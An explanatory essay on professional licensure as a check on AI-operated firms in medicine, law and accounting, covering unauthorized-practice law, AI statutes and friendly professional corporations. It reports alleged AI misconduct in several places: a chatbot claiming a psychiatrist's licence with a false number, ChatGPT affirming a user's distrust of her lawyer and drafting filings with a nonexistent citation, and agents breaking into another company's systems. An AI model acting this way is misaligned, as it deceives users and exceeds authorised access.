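# Professional licensure as a check on AI-run firms in medicine, law and accounting

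## What a professional licence does, and how it could hold an AI-run firm to account

Professional licensure allows only people whom a state has examined and approved to do certain kinds of work. In the United States it covers medicine, law and part of accounting, and the state can revoke the licence of anyone who abuses it. Lawmakers wrote these rules with human practitioners in mind. Software can now do much of the same work, so it matters whether requiring a licensed person still puts someone in charge of a case or only adds a name to it.

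A woman with a sore shoulder opens a hypothetical clinic's app. Software interviews her, picks prescription-strength naproxen (a common anti-inflammatory painkiller) and writes the note for her medical record. The prescription carries the name of a doctor she never meets. The software does not ask whether she takes a blood thinner, which she does. The combination makes serious bleeding more likely, and a week later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The doctor, the company that runs the clinic or the company that built the software could be held responsible, depending largely on which branch of the law the patient or the state uses.

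### What a licence consists of

A licence is a state's permission for a named person to practise a profession. Applicants earn it through education, examinations and usually a period of supervised work. It lets them perform reserved acts, which are tasks the law restricts to licensees. Under section 2052 of the California Business and Professions Code, for instance, anyone who diagnoses, treats or prescribes for a physical or mental condition without a certificate faces a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment or both. Licensees also get a protected title, such as "certified public accountant" (CPA), which nobody else may use. Someone can break the title rule without performing a reserved act.

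In return, the licensee owes duties to the client. One that closely fits the clinic appears in the Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct*, which bars a licensee from issuing a prescription without first obtaining enough information to establish a diagnosis and identify contraindications. These are reasons not to give this drug to this patient, such as the patient's use of a blood thinner. Utah also generally applies strict liability when its licensing division brings a civil or administrative case, so the division would not have to prove that the doctor knew about the gap in the interview.

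State licensing boards enforce those duties. They grant licences, set standards of conduct and discipline licensees. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), a medical board that receives a complaint can investigate, hold hearings, and suspend or revoke the doctor's licence. It can also impose probation, a public reprimand or a fine.

Licensing is usually justified as a way to assure competence where bad work does serious damage, and to protect people from deception about a competence they cannot judge for themselves. The *Uniform Accountancy Act* (2025) states both reasons clearly. It is a model statute from the accountants' national institute (AICPA) and the association of state accountancy boards (NASBA), and most states follow its main provisions. The woman with the sore shoulder cannot judge a choice of painkiller, whether a person or software makes it.

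Professional licensing assumes a human holder, so a program has no licence that a regulator could take away. The law firm Quarles & Brady notes in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that most state medical and pharmacy acts assume that licensed people issue prescriptions. Since January 2026, Oregon has expressly barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title.

### Four consequences that people confuse

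Board discipline applies to licensees. The Utah Code distinguishes "unprofessional conduct", which only a licensee or an applicant can commit, from "unlawful conduct", which anybody can commit. The accountancy model act makes the same distinction in its procedure. A board with probable cause against a licensee opens a hearing, but against anyone else it has to seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution. In the clinic's case, the medical board could take away the doctor's licence, but the clinic company and the software maker typically have no medical licence to take away.

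Malpractice liability lets the patient herself claim money for an injury caused by careless treatment. Both the doctor and the firm can be liable, but there is dispute over how far a firm is liable when no single person in it was careless. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce urged Pennsylvania's highest court to overturn a record $207 million verdict because no individual hospital employee had been found negligent, as Law360 reported in *Pa. Justices Urged To Toss $207M UPenn Med Mal Verdict*. That argument would matter a great deal to an AI-run clinic with almost no employees.

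An injured person can also sue the software maker, though generally on legal grounds other than malpractice. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, July 2026). Such claims are hard to win. According to *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability rules in healthcare, a defect in an AI system and its causal link to the injury can be so difficult to prove that victims bring claims against the practitioner or the hospital instead. Doctors seem to expect that they will be held responsible. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of AI tools for doctors, describes physicians as accepting medical and legal responsibility through what they write in the record.

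People who never treat anyone can be prosecuted for unauthorized practice, which means performing a reserved act without a licence. California's section 2052 also covers those who aid or abet the offence. *B&P C 2052*, a practice note from the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, cites an unpublished 2010 decision in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of the owner of a medical marijuana practice who had seen no patients himself. A doctor who helps an unlicensed person practise medicine commits unprofessional conduct under section 2264 of the California code, and in Utah it is unlawful for licensees to knowingly let someone else use their authority to practise.

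States can also use the same laws to ask a court to order a company to stop. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sought such an order against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator told a psychiatrist character, "Emilie", that he felt sad and tired, and the chatbot offered to book an assessment, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. The state does not have to show that anyone was harmed. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the company responds that its user-created characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. Another law firm, Duane Morris, noted in *No AI Law, No Problem* that no court had ruled on the allegations as of May 2026.

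A state can bring a consumer-protection suit against a business that has deceived or harmed its customers, whether or not the business or anyone in it holds a licence. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) mentions that Kentucky has filed one against the same company over harm to minors. The invented clinic could face such a suit if its app let the patient believe that a doctor had examined her.

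California had already adopted an intermediate approach in October 2025, months before Pennsylvania sued. An analysis for the California Legislature had found it uncertain whether the title laws bound AI programs or the companies behind them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) settled the question for health care by letting a licensing board seek an injunction against anyone who develops or deploys AI that falsely implies a health licence. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. A board can therefore act against a software maker, but only for falsely implying a licence. A clinic whose app was open about being software could give terrible advice without breaking this law.

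### How the three professions differ

Of the three professions, medicine reserves the most work for licence holders. Diagnosis, treatment and prescribing would cover nearly everything the clinic's software does, at least if a human did it. Each state has its own board or boards, and a doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is. A federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's version of that rule for telehealth in 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*. The licence is otherwise broad. States do not license physicians by specialty, according to FSMB, so the doctor behind the shoulder prescription could have trained as a pathologist.

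In law, the regulator is usually the state's highest court, though the bar, the lawyers' official organisation, does much of the daily work. The court admits people who pass an examination and a character check, and it can suspend or disbar them. Representing someone else in court is the clearest example of work reserved for licensed lawyers. Advising a client on how the law applies to her situation generally counts too, though the exact rule varies by state. Many state supreme courts treat the regulation of lawyers as their own power, so a legislature that wanted to let AI firms practise law might need the judges to agree.

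Accounting reserves far less work for licensees. Under the model act, only they may perform attest services and compilations. Attest services are chiefly audits and reviews, which give outsiders some assurance about a company's figures. Compilations are financial statements prepared to a professional standard without that assurance. Anyone may prepare tax returns or advise management, so an AI-run tax service needs no CPA under these rules as long as it does not use the title. Accounting is stricter about firms. The country's 55 accountancy boards license more than 653,000 CPAs (NASBA, 2025), but they also issue permits to firms, so they can discipline a company as well as a person. A CPA must perform audits through a firm that meets rules on ownership and outside review of its work.

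### The argument for licensure as a check, and what it depends on

The invented clinic is an AI-operated firm, a company in which AI does most of the work of serving clients and few or no humans handle individual cases. It is difficult to measure how close real firms are to this, but one rough gauge is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built from 240 freelance projects that human professionals had completed (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Human graders judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic reports 41.3% for its November 2026 model on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. However, the projects are things like 3D models, videos and floor plans. The researchers left out most legal work and any work that requires talking to the client, and the set includes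 no medicine or bookkeeping, so the figure is weak evidence about clinics in particular.

The optimistic argument is that even a clinic run by software needs a human willing to sign its prescriptions, because only humans hold licences and the law reserves prescribing to licensees. That person can refuse to sign, the licensing board can identify her, and she has a career to lose. A company can budget for damages, but a doctor can't pass the loss of her licence on to anyone else. According to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), regulatory frameworks around the world already require a licensed professional to remain responsible and accountable for safety-critical decisions about patients.

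This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if five conditions are all met. In practice, each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and they support one another. Imagining the clinic without each condition in turn is still useful, because the check fails if any one is missing.

1. The law reserves the task to licensees. American pharmacies sell low-dose naproxen off the shelf. If the software just told the woman to buy some, there would be no prescription to sign, and the company could let the doctor go. She might be independent, careful and afraid of her board, but nobody would have to ask her. (Whether the advice would itself count as practising medicine is a harder question.)

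2. The licensee is independent of the company. Suppose the doctor reads the file, sees that the interview skipped blood thinners, and wants to phone the patient. The company pays her, can end her contract at short notice, and wants an answer within a minute. If she won't sign, it will find a doctor who will. Many states have corporate practice bans, which forbid companies without a licensed owner to control a professional's judgment, because of this kind of pressure.

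3. The licensee reviews the work. Now the doctor owns the practice outright and answers to no investor, but she approves prescriptions fifty at a time from one-line summaries. Responsible review means that a licensee examines the case with the information, the time and the power to change or refuse the outcome. This doctor has the power and has skipped the rest. The patient ends up with somebody to sue, and with the same bleeding stomach.

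4. The state punishes violations. Imagine that the doctor starts out reading every file. Over the months she notices that nobody checks. Medical boards mostly work from complaints, and patients who don't know that software chose their drug have little reason to complain. She begins to skim, nothing happens to her, and a rival clinic that never read the files at all is charging less.

5. The state does not waive the rule, and the rule's own incentives do not undermine it. A waiver removes the doctor directly, and Utah has already let one AI system renew certain prescriptions without a clinician in real time. The incentives are subtler. Suppose the doctor thinks the software is wrong and types her reasons into it. In *It's still 100% on me*, physicians were unsure whether the feedback they gave an AI tool could count as medical documentation, and one worried about what it would mean in a malpractice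 case. A doctor with that worry may decide that it is safer to leave the software's choice alone and type nothing, even when she has spotted the missing question about blood thinners.

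## When software counts as practising medicine, law or accounting

When software produces only words, it is hardest to determine whether the law reserves the task for licensed professionals. In 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court after she died. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. A patient who already has her tablets can follow such a schedule without a new prescription, so a company can offer one without finding a doctor willing to sign it.

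### Information, forms, advice and binding acts

Software could help a patient who wants to stop a drug in four ways, and the law treats them differently.

General information is the same for every reader. A web page might explain that stopping an anti-seizure drug suddenly can cause seizures, and that doctors usually lower the dose in steps. Form-filling puts a person's details into a document whose content someone else has decided, as when software turns a neurologist's schedule into a calendar. Individual advice applies knowledge to one person's facts. For example, software might take a patient's dose and the date of her last seizure, then work out how much she should take each week. A binding act changes what other people may or must do. If the schedule calls for smaller tablets, a prescription allows a pharmacist to dispense them.

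California's section 2052 reserves both treatment and prescribing for licensed practitioners, though only prescribing normally involves a signature. Unlike the web page, a personal tapering schedule is meant for a particular person, so it looks like treatment in the ordinary sense. An unlicensed human who sold such schedules to strangers would have trouble arguing otherwise.

Statutes on practising law tend to be vaguer. The Illinois Attorney Act (Illinois General Assembly, *705 ILCS 205/1*) requires a licence from the state's supreme court to practise as an attorney or take payment for legal services, but the section does not define practice. The supreme court defined it in 1933 to cover court papers, legal instruments of all kinds and, in general, "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) quotes this definition in its complaint against OpenAI.

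Even helping someone fill in a form can be risky in Illinois. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* cites an earlier opinion on the Secretary of State's forms for setting up a company. Under that earlier opinion, a lay person may complete and file the forms, but anyone who helps or advises her is assisting unauthorized practice. Bar opinions like these do not bind courts, and other states are less strict.

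The accountancy model act does not require a licence to give advice, even on how to structure a business. Such advice can be as tailored to the client as a lawyer's, and as expensive if it is wrong.

| | Medicine | Law | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Open to anyone | Open to anyone | Open to anyone |
| Form-filling | Usually open | Varies by state | Mostly open, including tax returns |
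| Individual advice | Reserved if it amounts to diagnosis or treatment | Generally reserved | Open, without the CPA title |
| Binding act | Reserved: a prescription | Reserved: appearing in court for someone else | Reserved: an audit opinion |

For the acts in the bottom row, someone outside the company checks for the licence. Pharmacists won't dispense without a valid prescription, and a judge won't hear an unlicensed advocate, so an AI-operated firm has to find a licensee before it can deliver the service. Nobody checks for a licence before a firm gives advice, so the law has an effect only if a prosecutor, a regulator or an injured person brings a case afterwards.

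### Legal software in court

A federal judge in Texas gave the strictest answer in January 1999, in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology*. Parsons sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a consumer program with more than a hundred forms, including wills and leases. Users answered questions, and the program suggested suitable documents and adapted them to the answers. The judge held that this went beyond publishing a book of forms and barred the program's sale in the state. Within months, Texas legislators amended the statute so that selling legal software is not practising law if the product carries a clear and conspicuous statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The appeals court then threw out the injunction. The amendment also covers websites, so a chatbot company has a decent argument that a disclaimer is all it needs in Texas.

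*In re Reynoso* (2007) concerned a website that prepared bankruptcy petitions and advertised itself as an expert system that knew the law. A debtor paid $219 to use it, and it worked out which of his property he could keep and added the legal citations. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the vendor had practised law without a licence in California, because the software did far more than copy the debtor's answers onto a form. The judges limited their ruling to those facts and expressly left open whether software alone could amount to unauthorized practice.

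In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), customers in Missouri sued LegalZoom, whose website asked branching questions and returned a finished legal document. The judge did not object to selling blank forms and instructions, but saw little difference between LegalZoom's service and a lawyer who interviews a client and then drafts a document. LegalZoom argued that a machine did the work. The judge replied that an employee had written the program using Missouri law, so human input had created the document. He refused to rule for LegalZoom without a trial, and the parties settled before a jury could decide the case.

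That answer fits a large language model poorly. No OpenAI employee wrote a sequence of questions about Missouri wills, so a court that looks for the human author of the legal choices may not find one. But the legal problem with the three programs was that they chose a document, exemption or clause for the customer, and a chatbot that turns someone's story into a motion makes many more such choices than any of them did.

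*Lola v. Skadden* (2015) appears to favour the AI companies. David Lola, a lawyer, sorted documents for $25 an hour under detailed instructions. Federal overtime rules exclude people who are practising law, so he argued that his work was not legal practice. The federal appeals court in New York let his claim go ahead. It read North Carolina law as requiring at least some independent legal judgment, and reasoned that someone whose tasks a machine could perform entirely is not practising law. Taken literally, this would reduce the work reserved for lawyers as AI improved, since any task that software could perform entirely would stop being legal practice.

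The case is too limited to support that reading. It is a non-precedential order about one state's law, and the judges had mechanical sorting in mind. Their test was whether the work required independent judgment, and choosing which argument to put to a court seems to require plenty of it.

The Federal Trade Commission avoided the question of whether software was practising law when it pursued DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It alleged deception, saying that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's work. The final order, in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a lawyer. DoNotPay could still generate legal documents. This kind of enforcement poses little risk to a company that makes only modest claims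 about its service.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon's suit, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, is among the first to accuse the maker of a general chatbot of practising law. Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover from Nippon through her employer. Nippon stopped her benefits in 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she settled, gave up all related claims and had the case dismissed for good. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it. He replied that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case.

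According to Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. It drafted a motion arguing, among other things, that the lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. In February 2025 the judge refused to reopen the case, finding that she had merely had second thoughts.

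Dela Torre went on to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices in the old case. In a second lawsuit, to which she added Nippon as a defendant, she filed 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests that the court accept some fact without proof. One filing cited a 2013 South Carolina decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, which does not exist. When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot produced the same citation and a summary. Much of the evidence that ChatGPT wrote the papers consists of matches like this one or similarities in style, including matching "scales of justice" icons. However, Dela Torre had herself told the court that she saw ChatGPT as a tool for people without lawyers.

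Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, aided an abuse of the court process and practised law without a licence. It is asking for about $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

The last claim would be simple if a human had done the same work. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, applies a Minnesota test under which a lawyer takes on a client when someone seeks and receives legal advice that a reasonable person would rely on. She concludes that a human who assessed one woman's situation and helped draft her filings, as ChatGPT did, would probably have been practising law. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks the case would be easy to prove against an unlicensed friend who gave the same help.

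The harder issue is who legally did the practising. Nippon relies on the Attorney Act, under which "no person" may practise without a licence. The Illinois General Assembly's *705 ILCS 220/1* (1917) is closer to the facts, because it makes it unlawful for a corporation to "render or furnish legal services or advice". Kalish calls it the obvious fit, but Nippon did not plead it. Pleading it would not have settled the matter, because *705 ILCS 220/5* exempts non-profit corporations and those in "mercantile" business. OpenAI's parent foundation is a non-profit, though the company that runs ChatGPT is not.

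The wording of the Attorney Act offers some support to both sides. It denies a licence to any person more than 30 days behind on child support and forbids refusing one on account of sex, so its drafters evidently had human beings in mind. But it also preserves the exceptions in the corporate statute, a clause that would have little purpose if the Act never applied to corporations. The remedies are another obstacle for Nippon, because the Act provides for a civil penalty of up to $5,000, payable to a legal-aid foundation, and for actual damages, which is far short of $10 million. Licensing laws are also supposed to protect clients, and Nippon was the client's opponent.

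In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and "neither has nor uses any degree of legal ..." (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output in place of professional advice.

The first argument is weaker than it sounds because Nippon is suing OpenAI, which is a legal person, as stated in its reply brief. The argument about self-representation is stronger. A law library does not practise law when a litigant copies a motion out of one of its books, and many people have no other help. Pierga notes that people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025. Two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of such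 litigants' filings. But the exemption for people who represent themselves has never extended to those who help them.

OpenAI's reliance on its terms is also awkward because, as Nippon Life Insurance Company of America points out, OpenAI did not prohibit tailored legal advice until October 29, 2025, after many of the filings. Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that disclaimers are irrelevant and that the boundary between information and practice depends on what a system is built to do and to refuse.

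The parties also dispute whether ChatGPT can know or intend anything. Nippon cites OpenAI's description of its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal in an incident where they broke into another company's systems. The dispute matters mostly for the other two claims, since interfering with a contract requires knowing about the contract. A court would not need to decide what goes on inside the model to find that OpenAI had practised law. As of early October 2026, the judge had not ruled on the motion to dismiss.

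### Medical advice and insurers' decisions

The epilepsy suit raises the same issue in medicine, with a much worse injury. The accusation of unlicensed practice may matter to the parents less because it is an offence than because it describes ChatGPT's schedule as medical treatment. If the schedule was treatment, a court can ask what a competent doctor would have done before lowering the dose. If it was only information, whoever supplied it is much less likely to be liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable.

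If the allegation is right, ChatGPT made the schedule for her, and that is the only difference from the encyclopedia that matters under medical practice laws. The Florida pastor's suit over ChatGPT's health advice is similar, though Law360's summary of the case mentions no claim of unlicensed practice.

An Arizona case helps show when a decision is medical even if the person making it never meets the patient. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), a surgeon wanted to remove a patient's gallbladder, but John Murphy, a doctor employed by her insurer, would not certify the operation as medically necessary. The surgeon operated anyway, found a diseased gallbladder and complained to the state medical board. Murphy argued that his decision was about insurance cover, which was outside the board's authority. The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed because Murphy had used medical judgment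 to override the treating doctors.

By that reasoning, software that works out a tapering schedule is making a medical decision, whatever its maker calls it. But the board could act only because Murphy held a licence. If the insurer had used a program instead, the board would have had nobody to discipline, even though the decision would still have been medical.

Some states have since closed that gap for insurers by statute. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes a new Arizona law under which a health plan's medical director must personally review any denial based on medical necessity, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Texas forbids companies that review treatment requests to let an automated system make an adverse decision, even in part. Both laws assign a specific task to humans, so they apply whether or not a denial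 counts as practising medicine.

### Why accounting leaves so much open

An AI-operated accounting firm could do most of a small business's work without needing a CPA. It could record the transactions, close the books each month, prepare the tax return and advise the owner to buy a van before the end of the year. The firm needs a CPA when a bank asks for audited accounts before lending, though its software could still do much of the testing. This difference makes sense because the audit rule mainly protects the bank, which has to rely on figures that the borrower paid someone to check.

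Federal law sets a second boundary for tax work. It largely reserves representing taxpayers in disputes with the Internal Revenue Service to lawyers, CPAs and enrolled agents, who are tax specialists licensed by the Treasury, but not preparing tax returns. The IRS tried to make paid preparers pass an examination, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that preparing a return is not practising before the agency, and that the IRS had no power to impose the requirement. A few states, including California and Oregon, regulate paid preparers.

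The first condition mostly fails in accounting because legislators chose long ago not to require a licensed person for bookkeeping and tax returns. If software miscalculates someone's tax, she can lose a lot of money and may have claims in contract or negligence, but an accountancy board will usually not be involved.

### Statutes written for AI

Since 2025, several states have passed new laws rather than wait for courts to broaden the old definitions. Some of these laws cover titles. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, and Oregon's rule on nursing titles both prohibit software from passing as a licensed professional. In New York, according to Legal.io's *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, legislators have advanced a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

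A law that only restricts professional titles would not have covered the tapering schedule unless the chatbot had also claimed to be a doctor. Illinois and Nevada went further and reserved the work itself for licensed professionals, but only in mental health. Illinois's act, signed in August 2025, forbids any person or company to provide therapy, including by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensees may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it generates. The American Medical Association notes that the act does not apply to physicians.

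Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025, is more neatly drafted. It prohibits AI systems from providing a service that would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person". This wording avoids the main argument in the Nippon case, over whether a chatbot or its maker is a "person" who practises, because the test is what the work would be if a human did it. A legislature could add the same clause to its medical or legal practice act, and writing a tapering schedule for an individual patient would then very likely be reserved for licensed professionals.

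Utah took a lighter approach to mental health chatbots, allowing them if they disclose that they are not human and follow limits on advertising and the use of personal data.

Reserving work for licensed professionals does not settle which regulator is responsible for it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) examined Senate Bill 903, a proposal similar to Illinois's act, as it stood in April 2026. The bill would send violations to the "appropriate licensing board". But if a chatbot offers therapy without calling it counselling, psychology or anything else, that could be the medical board, the psychology board, the nursing board or the Board of Behavioral Sciences. The few AI complaints from the previous year that the Board of Behavioral Sciences described all concerned human therapists, such as one who had pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool.

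### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits a state's power to decide who may give advice. Critics of licensing laws argue that telling a willing listener what the law or a medical textbook implies for her is speech, whether or not the speaker has passed an examination. The usual reply is that a state may regulate professional conduct even when it involves talking. The Supreme Court accepted this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), but refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection.

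Upsolve, a non-profit, tested the objection in court. It wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help New Yorkers respond to debt-collection suits, mainly by advising them on a short standard form. In 2022 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing its unauthorized practice laws against the programme. The appeals court vacated that order in September 2025, in *Upsolve v. James*. It agreed that the laws restricted the volunteers' speech, but considered them content-neutral. New York therefore only has to meet intermediate scrutiny, by showing that the laws serve an important interest and do not burden much more speech than necessary.

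*Chiles v. Salazar* has made the reply harder to rely on, because a state can no longer put a conversation beyond the First Amendment by calling it treatment. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state ban on therapy that aims to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had upheld the ban as a regulation of treatment. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for her, eight to one, holding that the ban, as applied to her talk therapy, discriminated between viewpoints and that the lower courts should have examined it far more strictly.

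Still, the decision probably does not mean that courts will strike down the AI laws. Colorado punished counsellors for taking one side of an argument with a young client but let them take the other. Nevada's rule applies to a therapy chatbot whatever it tells its users, and the Attorney Act applies whether the advice is to sue or to settle. Courts may well treat such laws as the appeals court treated New York's.

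Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is anybody's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech. AI companies can respond that their users have a right to receive information, whatever its source, an argument with a respectable history.

A state takes much less legal risk when it restricts binding acts. A prescription authorizes a pharmacist to dispense a drug, and few people would call it an expression of opinion. But a law that reserved only such acts for licensed professionals would not cover the tapering schedule.

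## Company control of medical practices: the ban and the way around it

The company behind an AI-run clinic has a strong incentive to pick a compliant doctor to sign its prescriptions. Many states have corporate practice bans, which are meant to prevent this and also bar a lay company (one that people without a medical licence own or run) from employing doctors to treat patients. But companies get around the bans by running clinics that doctors own on paper, and those doctors may have a lot to lose if they refuse the company anything.

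### Where the ban comes from

California's ban comes from two sections of its Business and Professions Code. Section 2052 requires a certificate to practise medicine, and section 2400 denies corporations any professional rights, privileges or powers. A company cannot earn a certificate, so courts have concluded that it generally cannot treat patients through doctors it employs.

California's supreme court explained the theory behind the ban in a dental case, *Parker v. Board of Dental Examiners* (1932). The judges wrote that a licensee must have "consciousness, learning, skill and good moral character", and that only individuals have these, in a passage that the California Medical Association (2026) quotes in a court brief. Software now arguably has learning and skill. Illinois's supreme court took a similar view in *People v. United Medical Service* (1936), when it ruled against a company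 that ran a Chicago clinic with licensed doctors.

By 1938, in *People v. Pacific Health Corporation*, the California judges saw the main danger as the conflict between a doctor's professional obligations and her employer's profit motive. The company argued that its doctors were independent contractors, but the judges dismissed this as a technical distinction. In 1982 the state's attorney general added that licensing depends on one person's qualifications, responsibility and exposure to punishment, and that a company does not fit naturally into that scheme.

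The ban has many exceptions. The California Attorney General (2026) lists medical schools, nonprofit community clinics and some health maintenance organizations, which are insurers that also provide care. Health plans may employ doctors, but according to the California Legislature they must show that financial managers do not hinder medical decisions. The rules for hospitals are less clear. A 1965 decision let a nonprofit hospital employ radiologists as long as it did not interfere with their work, but in 1971 the attorney general advised that such hospitals may not employ doctors to treat patients. In *Conrad v. Medical Board* (1996), the court considered whether a statute had exempted public hospital districts and applied the ban to them.

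Some other states are much looser. Illinois has let licensed hospitals employ doctors since a 1997 decision, and Florida has no general ban on company control of medical practices, though many lay-owned clinics there need a clinic licence. California's rules still matter elsewhere. According to Faegre Drinker's *MSO-PC Structures in the Crosshairs* (2026), many companies write their contracts to satisfy California and New Jersey law so that they can use one structure in all fifty states.

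### Owning a practice and controlling one

A lay company breaks California's ban just by owning a clinic. In *Steinsmith v. Medical Board* (2000), the court held that a clinic's lay owners were practising medicine without a licence even though they handled only its business affairs.

Doctors, however, may own a practice through a professional corporation. Licensed doctors must hold at least 51% of the shares, and only certain other licensed professionals may hold the rest. One doctor can be the sole shareholder, sole director, president and treasurer. This suits small practices, and it also allows an outside party to deal with only one person.

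A company can control a practice without owning a share of it, and two Californian decisions show roughly how much control the law allows. In *Epic Medical Management v. Paquette* (2015), the court upheld a contract under which a management company leased the offices, supplied the equipment and did the billing and marketing, while the doctor kept full control of medical decisions. In *People ex rel. Allstate v. Discovery Radiology Physicians* (2023), the court treated a manager as practising medicine if he chose the doctors, set their caseloads and pay, selected the equipment and made the billing decisions. The manager in that case had also created the medical corporation and then recruited doctors to own it.

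The *Epic* judges asked whether the lay company exercises control over the doctor's practice or "has retained the right to exercise" control over it. If a retained right is enough, a company can break the ban by signing a contract that gives it this right, even if it never uses the right.

### How a friendly professional corporation works

A friendly professional corporation is a practice owned by a licensee whom a management company has chosen and bound by contract. The company supplies staff, software, marketing and billing for a fee. Faegre Drinker reports that most California telehealth businesses use this general type of arrangement.

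In an invented example, a medical practice collects $10 million a year from patients and insurers. The management company first asks Dr. Reyes, whom it already knows, to own all the practice's shares, and it prepares the papers. She also signs a contract to advise the company for a salary, and the company can end that contract at any time.

Next, her corporation signs a long-term management contract with the company. The company will provide the premises, equipment, receptionists, booking system and medical records software, and the corporation may not get these from anyone else.

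The practice pays its twelve clinicians $3 million and the company a $6.9 million fee, and keeps $100,000. California's attorney general advised in 1972 that a lay company may not have an interest in a medical practice's net profits. Here the fee takes nearly all the profit before it can appear in the practice's accounts. If the services cost the company $5.5 million, its investors earn $1.4 million, while Dr. Reyes's corporation earns $100,000. Saran, Watkins and colleagues (2024) explain in *California Court Decision Further Scrutinizes the Friendly PC Model* that the fee is supposed to match the value of the services. That is hard to check when one company sells them all as a package. Saran, Watkins and colleagues add that many management companies also lend the practice money to cover its expenses, including doctors' pay, so the practice may be in debt to the management company.

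The arrangement depends on the share-transfer agreement, which lawyers also call a continuity agreement or an assignable option. Dr. Reyes may not sell her shares without the company's consent, and she must transfer them to a doctor the company chooses if certain events happen. Some of these triggers are uncontroversial, such as her death or the loss of her licence. In her case, the end of the advisory contract is also a trigger, so the company can take the practice away from her by sending a letter that ends the contract.

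The company then does not need a formal right to hire clinicians or set their hours. It can sincerely agree in the contract to reserve those decisions for Dr. Reyes.

| Disagreement | What Dr. Reyes can do | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants shorter appointments | Refuse, because the contract gives her the decision | End her advisory contract, which moves her shares to another doctor |
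| The company wants a clinician dismissed | Refuse | Appoint an owner who will agree |
| She thinks the fee is too high | Object, but not hire a rival | Continue to charge it |
| She wants to end the management contract | Give notice | Take the shares, so that she leaves and the practice stays |

Dr. Reyes can therefore refuse the company about once before she loses her shares. Even if she kept them, the year's $100,000 surplus would pay the clinicians for only 12 days while she looked for a new office, staff and billing system. A clinician can also refuse, but the practice's owner can dismiss him.

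### The same clinic with an AI system

Suppose the management company builds an AI system that interviews patients, proposes diagnoses and drafts prescriptions. Ten of the twelve clinicians leave, and the remaining two, Dr. Reyes and a colleague, approve what the software proposes. Pay falls to $0.5 million, the fee rises to $9.4 million because it now covers the AI, and the practice keeps $0.1 million as before.

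The doctor still owns all the shares, so the arrangement complies with the ownership rules as much as it did before. But the company now supplies most of the medical work as well as the office and the billing. Under *Epic*, the contract was lawful because the manager's work could be separated from the doctor's decisions. That separation is difficult when the same program books the patient, questions her and suggests the drug.

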